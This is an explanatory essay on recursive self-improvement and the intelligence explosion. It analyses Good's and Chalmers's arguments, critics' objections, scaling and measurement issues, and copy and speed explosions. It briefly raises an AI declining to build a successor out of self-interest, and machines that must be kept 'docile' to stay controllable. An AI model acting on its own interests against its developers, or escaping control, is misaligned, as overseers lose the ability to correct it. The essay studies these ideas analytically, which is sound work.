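# Is recursive self-improvement of artificial minds self-evident or an unsupported premise?

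## The claim and the words it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build or become better AI systems, which are also better at making further improvements. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence, to far beyond the human level, that this process would cause. The idea dates from the 1960s. For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, but economists and the companies that build AI now work on it too. Some supporters have treated the idea as close to obvious, while critics reply that assuming it is unjustified.

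The classic statement of the claim is a few sentences by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

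The definition implies that the machine designs machines better than people do, but not that its first design will be much better than itself or that the design after that will come any sooner. The word "unquestionably" is used in place of an argument for those last two claims.

Good's "unquestionably" is odd because he hedged almost everything else. He called the paper speculative. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and only "fairly probable" that a machine with ordinary human abilities could become ultraintelligent at double the cost. He also began by saying that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says many people have since questioned the word, though he himself defends a version of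 the thesis. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence as an example of the assumption that fully automating AI research is enough to cause an explosion. In their models, an explosion may not happen, because new ideas get harder to find or a shortage of another input holds the process back.

The question is relevant in 2026 because AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under the direction of people, who still set the priorities.

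### How developers make and improve a language model

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A training program sets the weights, rather than a programmer choosing them one by one. The program feeds the network passages from a huge collection of books, web pages and source code, compares each prediction with the token that comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

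This phase is called pretraining. Researchers judge it by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on a single token is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Researchers report the average over many tokens, and lower is better. After pretraining, developers train the model further, often on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can mark.

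Compute is the amount of computation needed to train or run a system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one called SWE-bench, in which the model gets a real codebase and bug report, writes a repair, and passes if the repair satisfies the project's own tests. Loss and benchmark scores measure different things. A model with a lower loss predicts text better, but people have to test whether it also repairs software or designs models better.

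Developers can improve a model by spending more compute or by getting more out of the compute they have. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that chips deliver about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, that spending on chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these increase what the report calls effective compute a little over elevenfold a year, which it rounds down to ten. Good's argument is about design, whereas much of that growth comes from spending more on chips. But the algorithmic gains are also large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

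### What the "self" refers to

The phrase "self-improvement" suggests a program that rewrites its own code, and much of the early literature described such a program. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a dated list of what writers have meant by the term, includes Yudkowsky's "seed AI" of 2007, a system designed to understand and modify itself. The strictest version is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that this machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Working systems have dropped the proof requirement and test their changes on benchmarks instead.

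Some of these systems do revise their own instructions, the notes and skills they keep between tasks, the code around the model or, in a few cases, the model's weights. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), points out that writers use "self-improvement" for everything from a model revising its own answer to a system that conducts AI research.

A language model, though, cannot easily make large gains by rewriting itself, because neither it nor a programmer can read through its weights and correct them like text. Getting much better weights usually means training a new model, which takes chips, data, code and a long series of experiments. So in 2026 "self-improvement" usually means that an AI system helps to build its successor. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) applies the term when AI systems help train their successors. Anthropic uses it more narrowly, for a system "capable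 of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable.

Building a successor involves many jobs. Anthropic divides them into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results, choosing what to try next). OpenAI also includes writing tests to evaluate a model, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combining the ideas that worked in one main training run; a failure at any point can hold up everything else. An AI system can take over some of this work and leave the rest to people. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a present in which specialised tools automate parts of research, and contrasts this with the older picture of a single entity modifying itself.

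Good considered both machines that design better machines and machines that improve themselves. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. He also mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment".

Any form of recursive self-improvement needs a way to tell a better version from a worse one. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be and discusses a technical paper's point that every improvement loop relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement. A test suite can provide that signal for a software repair, but it is much less clear what could provide it for the choice of a research question.

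### Three claims under one name

People who say that AI will improve itself may be asserting any of the following:

1. AI systems can get better.
2. AI systems can do the improving.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier.

Nobody disputes that AI systems can get better; the factor of 700 is one measure of how much they have. AI systems can also do at least some of the improving. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun notes that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. How much of the work AI can take over is a question of degree. Whether each improvement makes the next one easier is a separate question about how successive improvements compare, and it would remain open even if AI did all the work.

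A runner can lower her own times by training, and as she gets fitter she can run more miles in a week. Yet the first year of training might take half an hour off her marathon time, the second ten minutes and the third two. Her improvement feeds back into her training, but each further minute still takes more work than the last.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, says "recursive gain" occurs when a system helps build a successor that is more efficient at improving AI. The successor can make the next similar-sized improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. Sunehag's definition of recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems. By this test, a model that helps engineers build a better chatbot has not shown anything recursive unless the new model is also better at improving models.

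Progress can speed up even when each improvement is harder than the last. Suppose three successive improvements take 100, 200 and 400 hours of work, while the number of workers, human or machine, grows from one to four to sixteen. The first improvement arrives after 100 hours, the second 50 hours later and the third 25 hours after that. These numbers are invented, but Sunehag makes the same point and cites economists who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries. Increasingly frequent releases are therefore weak evidence that improvement is getting easier, unless one also knows how much effort went into them.

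A process can feed itself and still die down. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Enrico Fermi's team gradually pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. After the last one, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Fissions had been setting off further fissions all along, but now each neutron led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron (1.0006). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold for AI, where improvement begins to amplify itself because the added research productivity outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. This threshold is not a particular level of intelligence, whereas Good had tied his explosion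 to one.

Much of the public argument conflates different meanings of "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found some people using the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI development, others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for improvement that needs no people. Because of this confusion, its researchers stopped using the phrase in a technical sense. Whether improvement needs people is also a separate question from whether advances get easier. A company could remove every human from its laboratory and still find each advance harder than the last, or keep humans in charge of every decision and find the work getting steadily easier.

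### What "self-evident" and "unsupported" can mean

A person who calls a premise self-evident may mean that it is true by definition. If we accept Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and agree that designing machines is an intellectual activity, it follows that such a machine designs machines better than any human. This premise needs no evidence, so it is a mistake to call it unsupported, but we can't infer from it whether such a machine will ever exist. The philosopher David Chalmers, who turned Good's argument into numbered premises, labels some of his supporting steps "definitional" in *The Singularity* (2010). A critic can fairly attack the vocabulary, because if "intelligence" does not name one thing that we can compare between systems, a definition that uses it may describe nothing.

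Someone who calls the premise self-evident may mean that it follows obviously from facts everyone accepts. "AI systems can get better" is self-evident in this sense, because the evidence is so familiar that people leave it out. Here "unsupported" means that the accepted facts don't establish the premise. For example, someone might argue that because AI now writes much of the code at AI companies and is improving quickly, each round of improvement will be easier than the last. Both facts could be true and the conclusion still false, if the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets more helpful. A critic can object to this inference without thinking the conclusion false, because the argument hasn't ruled that possibility out.

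Finally, "self-evident" may only mean unquestioned, which describes the audience rather than the premise. Such a premise is unsupported, because nobody has given a reason for it. A recent example comes from a video that Anthropic made for investors in November 2026, which Willison transcribed. In it, the company says that "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less compute, "build on each other". The arithmetic is right, since a fourfold saving followed by a twofold saving makes an eightfold one, but it doesn't show how hard the next twofold saving will be to find. The company also says it believes that its model Claude will come to find such savings by itself and at a growing rate, but it gives no support for this in the passage beyond its own belief.

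The belief in recursive self-improvement could still be correct. Calling it unsupported means that people have not yet produced adequate reasons for it, not that it is false. Lack of support is a reason to suspend judgement, and the opposite premise, that improvement must peter out, needs support just as much. Good's paper includes a guess, for which he admitted he had little evidence, that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network. He thought the network would pick up the meanings of words through reinforcement, much as a child does, without anyone first solving all the problems of semantics. He was wrong in guessing that the machine would exist by 2000, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that learned language from examples.

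## The argument in stages, and what its definitions assume

Good's definition supports only the first step of his argument. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a machine better than the best one people could design. Since people designed it, it is no better than that best one, so it can design a machine better than itself. This reasoning, which Chalmers sets out at the start of his 2010 paper, needs no evidence beyond the definition, as long as we can rank machines from worse to better.

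We can't just repeat the reasoning for the second machine. To show that it can design an even better one, we would need to know that it is a better designer than the machine that made it, but Good's definition compares machines only with people. The second machine might be better than its maker at mathematics and languages but no better at designing machines, and then the series would end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good assumed the step would repeat without saying so. Chalmers made that assumption an explicit premise and divided the argument into stages, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which stage they rejected.

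### Three premises and a proviso

Chalmers writes "AI" for human-level AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows, and he adds the proviso "absent defeaters" to every line:

1. Before long, human-level AI will exist.
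2. Soon after human-level AI exists, AI+ will exist too.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, AI++ will exist too.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. The conclusion follows logically from them. All three are substantive, because the definitions specify what would count as AI+ or AI++ but leave open whether anyone will ever build it. The timing is loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

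A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision by people or machines not to build the next system. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation, since an AI+ might realise that creating a successor was against its own interests. Governments might also intervene. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not, for fear that a foreign power would build such systems first.

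The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk in New York and thought this proviso made it empty. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he recalls Chalmers saying that a defeater was more or less anything people or nature could do to hinder AI development. The argument then amounts to saying that something is true unless something proves it untrue. Pigliucci would be right about a proviso that broad, but the one in the published paper covers only obstacles to using an ability. If the ability is missing, perhaps because intelligence has a ceiling just above ours, a premise is false despite the proviso.

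Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of ability. Imagine an AI+ that knows how to design a better system but can't get enough chips to train it. The amplification premise survives if we call the shortage a defeater, and is false if we say that the AI+ lacks the ability, but the facts are the same and there is no explosion in either case. The economic models of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in which a shortage of some other input can hold the process back, may be compatible with Chalmers's conclusion, depending on how one classifies the shortage.

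### Reaching the human level

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that people could copy the workings of a brain:

1. The human brain is a machine. (Substantive.)
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long. (Substantive.)
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI. (True by definition, if we measure intelligence by behaviour.)

Emulating a brain, in this sense, means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that such a copy might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he stipulates that only behaviour counts, because a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

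Others deny that an ordinary computer could match a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need an ordinary computer, because if brains exploit some special physical process, engineers may be able to exploit it too. This leaves the possibility that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways that nobody can reproduce. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider it entirely settled.

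Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Both the premise and the inference are substantive claims, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in the inference in a commentary on the paper. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in many billions, anyone who asks how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did, so our own existence tells us less than it seems to about how easy the process is. In his 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers relied mainly on the argument from emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

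### Going past the human level

The extension premise takes us from human-level AI to AI+. Chalmers starts from the observation that computing products soon become obsolete, and expects the same of the first human-level AI. To make this precise he introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". He then argues:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it. (Substantive.)
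2. If an extendible method produced it, we will soon have the capacity to extend the method. (True by definition.)
3. Extending the method will yield AI+. (True by definition, according to Chalmers.)

If we couldn't soon extend a method, it wouldn't be easy to improve, so it wouldn't be extendible. A method also isn't extendible if improving it produces nothing more intelligent. Attacking steps 2 and 3 therefore doesn't help someone who doubts the extension premise. They need to dispute whether the method that first reaches the human level will be extendible, which can't be settled by definition.

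Step 3 is a little less secure than Chalmers suggests. A human-level AI need only match an average person, but AI+ must be more intelligent than the most intelligent person alive. An improved method might easily produce a system that is somewhat more intelligent than the first but still well short of AI+. Step 3 is true by definition only if "extendible" means that the method can be improved enough to produce AI+, which makes it harder to show that any real method is extendible.

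Chalmers gives two examples of methods for creating human-level intelligence that may not produce greater intelligence when improved. One is biological reproduction. Getting better at it in any ordinary sense doesn't produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change this. The other is brain emulation. A better emulation is a more faithful one, and once an emulation of an average person behaves just like that person, more fidelity won't make it more intelligent.

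Emulation poses a problem for the whole argument because it is Chalmers's main reason for believing that people can build human-level AI, yet he admits that it doesn't clearly lead to AI+. If emulation were the only way to reach the human level, the equivalence premise could be true and the extension premise false. He therefore weakens step 1 to the claim that either an extendible method will produce human-level AI directly, or a non-extendible method will soon lead to an extendible one. For instance, researchers could experiment on emulated brains, or modify them, and learn enough to design something better. That is plausible, but it is a further claim about what researchers would find, and the definition of "extendible" doesn't support it.

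He has more confidence in other methods. Almost every program could be better, so an AI that people had programmed directly would presumably be improvable too. If machine learning produced the AI, people could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, and the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which is good evidence that the method has been extendible so far. Step 1, however, concerns the human level, and a critic could hold that improvement becomes much harder there.

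Chalmers considers a few ways that could happen. Humans might be near the maximum possible intelligence, or on a local peak with no easy path upward. Or our ability to create intelligence might run out just as we matched our own. He finds all of these unlikely, since it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to fall exactly where evolution left us. A limit near human level would be less of a coincidence for a system that learned mainly by predicting human writing. But developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, where the training signal doesn't depend on a person having written down the answer.

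The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the premise on different grounds. Awret (2012), *Introduction*, summarises his commentary as arguing that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable, so nobody can count on extending hardware. McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite amount of improvement is enough to get from human-level AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would presumably come up with new methods of their own.

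### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers argues for the amplification premise by mathematical induction. This method proves that something holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first, and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

Let AI(1) be the first AI+ and AI(0) its creator, which may be human. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another only if the difference is at least δ. After that, each AI(n+1) is a system that AI(n) created and that is significantly more intelligent than AI(n). The argument is then:

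1. If there is AI+, there is an AI(1). (True by definition.)
2. For every n above zero, if there is an AI(n), then absent defeaters there will be an AI(n+1). (Substantive.)
3. If there is an AI(n) for every n, there will be AI++. (Substantive, though a suitable choice of δ can guarantee it.)

The argument depends mainly on step 2, which Chalmers derives from three claims. Two are true by definition. AI(n) is more intelligent than its creator, and it will use the abilities it has unless a defeater prevents it. The third, substantive claim is that because AI(n) is significantly more intelligent than AI(n−1), it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AI(n−1) could create. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this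 thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Whether a series of machines, each more intelligent than its creator, reaches AI++ depends on the size of the gains. Suppose that AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the series gets there in 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is a little over 100. But if the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the total gain will never exceed about 21%, even if the series goes on forever.

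Both series begin with a machine that builds another 10% better than itself, so seeing this happen once, or even a few times, would not establish the amplification premise. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, also treats the matter as open, because showing that systems have become better at making improvements over a limited number of generations would not show that the acceleration will last.

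McDermott argued in his commentary that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already exclude such a series, because every increase must be at least δ. He is formally right, but real gains could still shrink below δ. Some machine in the series would then not count as an AI(n+1), and step 2 would be false. Chalmers accepts that one can question step 2 in this way.

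The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. But Chalmers doesn't need it to hold for every possible system or indefinitely. It would be enough for some class of systems to sustain the process for, say, 100 steps, if the steps are large enough. A hundredfold increase in 100 steps requires a gain of about 4.7% per step. The induction also doesn't establish when AI++ would arrive. To conclude that it would come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

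In 2012 Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because the success of his argument might largely depend on it. Awret reports, however, that one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. The philosopher David Thorstad has since focused his criticism on growth in intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect the growth to continue.

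### How the choice of scale affects the argument

"Proportionate" only means something if intelligence comes in amounts. Chalmers initially assumes a measure that gives every system a number. He then admits that if the argument succeeds on one such measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The table below gives three scores for each generation in one imaginary series of machines. Score A doubles with every generation, score B is the base-2 logarithm of A, and score C is 1 − 100/A.

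| Generation | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 8.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 800 | 9.6 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 13.6 | 0.992 |

All three scores rank the machines in the same order. On score A, intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold by the seventh generation. On score B, each generation adds one point, so a hundredfold rise, from 6.6 to 664, would take 658 generations. On score C, each gain is half the previous one and no machine ever reaches 1, which looks just like McDermott's shrinking series. Someone who could tell only which of two machines was more intelligent would have no grounds for choosing among the scores, so they couldn't tell whether this was an explosion.

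Real measurements raise the same difficulty. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs, and takes this as a sign that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. If we measured strength by those odds, the same programs would show exponential improvement.

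Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones, so that AI++ really would be far beyond the human level. This rules out score C if we feel sure that the machines in the table are getting further ahead of us. Our intuitions, however, are mostly about order. Comparing a person with a mouse gives us some sense of a large distance, but we have nothing similar for two machines that are both more intelligent than any human. His alternative version of the argument replaces intelligence with any self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, but it still needs a scale on which increases can be proportionate.

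Describing what the machines could do is safer than scoring their intelligence. In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved over five years in the Manhattan Project. Whether and when such a being will exist doesn't depend on how we choose to score intelligence.

### Definition, assertion and faith

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the best-known complaint about the role of definitions. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang (2021) compares Good with St Anselm of Canterbury. Anselm argued in the eleventh century that God is by definition the greatest being we can imagine, that a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't, and that God must therefore exist. Critics object that nobody can define a being into existence. Chiang thinks Good's argument relies on its initial definition in a similar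 way, and that defining an ultraintelligent machine gives us no reason to think we can build one.

Good defined the machine and asked what would happen if one existed, but he treated whether it would be built as a separate question and gave odds on it, so he didn't quite make Anselm's mistake. Chalmers likewise argues for human-level AI from brains and evolution, not from the meaning of a word. The comparison with Anselm fits better where Good moves from a machine that outdoes people to a series of machines that outdo each other. Chiang illustrates what the definition leaves out by supposing that a person with an IQ of 300 could raise other people's IQs, but only to 200. Other people would benefit enormously, and then the process would stop. Nothing in the definition of a person with an IQ of 300 rules this out.

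The monk Gaunilo, a contemporary of Anselm, replied to him with a parody, an argument of the same form for the existence of a perfect island. Chalmers reports that a teacher in the audience at Berkeley parodied Good's argument in a similar way. In this parody, a superteacher is one whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which few people expect. Chalmers answers that we may not know how to teach a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain may also bring diminishing returns. A supporter of Good can say that designing AI is different in these respects, but must then defend those differences, since the two arguments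 have the same form.

Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers refused to define his terms and gave no reasons for his premises, leaving everyone else to prove him wrong. That may have been fair to the talk, but the paper defines human-level AI, AI+ and AI++ and offers at least one argument for each premise. *The Singularity, Again*, a post on a philosophy blog, accuses Pigliucci of a very poor grasp of Chalmers's argument. Pigliucci's objection about definitions still has some merit, because Chalmers defines each level by comparing intelligences, and those definitions are only as clear as the idea of intelligence they assume.

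Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make the more sweeping accusation that people who believe the singularity will arrive within about a century are fideists. A fideist holds that one ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. They say a rationalist requires a deductive proof or argument to believe in something weighty that nobody has yet seen, while an empiricist requires direct perception of it. They find neither a sound argument nor a perception to support this belief about the singularity, and they doubt that anyone should take fideists seriously in science and engineering.

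This classification allows for almost nothing between proof and faith. The empiricist test, as Bringsjord and Bringsjord state it, excludes every forecast, because nobody can directly perceive an event that hasn't happened. Yet people often make reasonable forecasts from trends and known mechanisms, with varying degrees of confidence. Bringsjord and Bringsjord also thought observation counted against the singularity, since a sharp toddler used language far better than any computer. That was a fair point in 2011 but is no longer true. The change is evidence about how close machines can come to the human level, but it doesn't show whether the proportionality thesis holds.

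In his 2012 reply, Chalmers responds to a different argument by Selmer Bringsjord, not to the accusation of faith. Bringsjord held that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful mathematical kind and so could never produce AI++. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same mathematical class, which could also include minds much more intelligent than ours.

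Chalmers's claim is also more modest than the belief the Bringsjords describe. He said that he had no knockdown arguments, only a prima facie case, meaning one that stands until someone produces a good reason against it. He thought opponents should say which obstacle would stop the process, and supporters should argue that there will be no such obstacle. Thorstad thinks a prima facie case isn't enough, because sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is implausible from the outset and so needs very strong evidence. They therefore disagree partly about how likely an intelligence explosion was before anyone offered an argument. Chalmers's practical conclusion needs a much weaker case. He wrote in 2012 that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred or so people think hard about it.

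### Multiplying the premises

Each premise of an argument can be likely even when it is unlikely that all of them are true. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 80% to each of four premises: people will build human-level AI, the method will be extendible or soon lead to one that is, proportionality will hold for long enough, and no defeater will intervene. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so this person should expect at least one to be false. At 90% each the figure is 66%, and at 70% it is 24%.

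The premises are not independent, however. If intelligence is fairly easy to engineer, people are more likely to reach the human level and to get past it, and their machines are more likely to continue the process. Suppose there is a 70% chance that intelligence is fairly easy to engineer, in which case each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and a 30% chance that it is harder, in which case each has a 45% chance. Each premise is still 80% likely on its own, but the chance that all four are true is now about 58%.

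Other connections lower the figure. If brain emulation is the way to human-level AI, the equivalence premise is true but the extension premise becomes more doubtful. The more plausible an explosion looks, the more reason governments have to prevent it, so evidence for proportionality may also make a defeater more likely. If we know only that each premise is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 20% (if no two ever fail together) to 80% (if all four always fail together).

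To avoid this problem, one can estimate the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For example, one would estimate how likely AI+ is given human-level AI, and then how likely proportionality is given both. Multiplying these estimates gives the right result without assuming independence, and four estimates of 80% would again give 41%. But these probabilities are harder to estimate than they look, because we have to imagine what else we would have learned by then. People who already had AI+ would know much more than we do about how hard it is to improve a mind.

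Even a correct figure would be the probability that this chain holds, and AI++ could come about in some other way. Chalmers mentions people who enhance their own brains and then discover further enhancements. He also points out that the process could begin well below the human level, since a much less capable system might be able to design a better one, which could then do the same.

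## What copying a mind adds

Chalmers's premises go straight from human-level AI to AI+. Other versions of the argument add a step in between, in which the human-level AI's builders make a great many copies of it and run them on faster chips. The copies don't have to be more intelligent than the original, so this step doesn't need the proportionality thesis or a scale of intelligence.

### Why copying is the least disputed step

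An AI system is software. A language model, for example, consists of its weights and some code that does arithmetic with them. Anyone who has both can copy the model exactly and run as many copies at once as their chips allow. AI companies already do this, which is how one model can serve many people at the same time. Nobody can copy a trained scientist, and training another one takes decades and produces a different scientist.

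Solomonoff (1985) pointed out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because the contents of one machine's memory can be copied quickly into another. Anything a copy learns later can be shared the same way. If one copy finds a better way to run an experiment, its developers can give its notes or retrained weights to all the others. Combining what many copies have learned separately is harder, because two sets of changes to the same weights may interfere with each other.

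The copies still need hardware. Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand machines would have cost $100 billion. He expected the price to halve every four years, so after forty years all ten thousand would cost about $100 million. If the first human-level AI takes a whole data centre to run, nobody will run many copies until chips get cheaper or the software gets more efficient.

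Even critics of the intelligence explosion rarely deny that AI systems can be copied. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang accepts that AI programs could possibly take over from the billions of people who now drive technological progress, and objects mainly to the number of programs needed and their cost. Brain emulations can also be copied. Chalmers doubts that improving their accuracy alone could make them more intelligent, but he suggests that emulations running on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might still create AI+ much sooner than people could without them.

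### More minds, faster minds and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

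Copying produces more minds, and better chips produce faster ones, but neither makes the minds think better. Bostrom expects large gains in speed because electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. But that figure compares only components, and a program that needs a vast number of operations for each thought could still think slowly on very fast ones.

Ten minds are not equivalent to one mind running ten times faster. In an example from the reading-group post, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would. A group must also divide its work and spend time communicating. The post suggests that a fast mind can therefore do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A group may have more varied knowledge, but a fast mind could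 try varied approaches one after another.

Bostrom argues that more minds, faster minds and better minds could each eventually produce the other two, and so accomplish the same things. By this argument, copies of a human-level AI could make up for their ordinary intelligence by building something more intelligent. But that assumes they would succeed, which is what Chalmers's extension premise asserts, so it can't support that premise.

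The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't increase intelligence, giving the example of a dog that thinks very fast. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He also says that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. He considers Walsh's argument speculation until someone can test it on an accurate simulation of a dog. The comparison with the processor works only because programmers can write a speech-recognition program for the processor to run, and we don't know whether a dog's brain could acquire the equivalent for chess. In any case, a human-level AI would start with a person's abilities.

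He also denies that buying more hardware counts as recursive improvement, because the system doesn't get better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to invent a faster kind of memory, not just install more of the same kind.

### The speed explosion

An AI that designs the chips it runs on could keep making itself faster. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work by human-level designers. AI designers that think as fast as people finish the first doubling in two years. They then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year, and the two years of work after that take six months. The total is

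2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. This is less than four for every *n*, so the designers would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. These doublings make the designers faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, but notes that the two kinds of growth could combine. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would grow past every finite level in the same four years.

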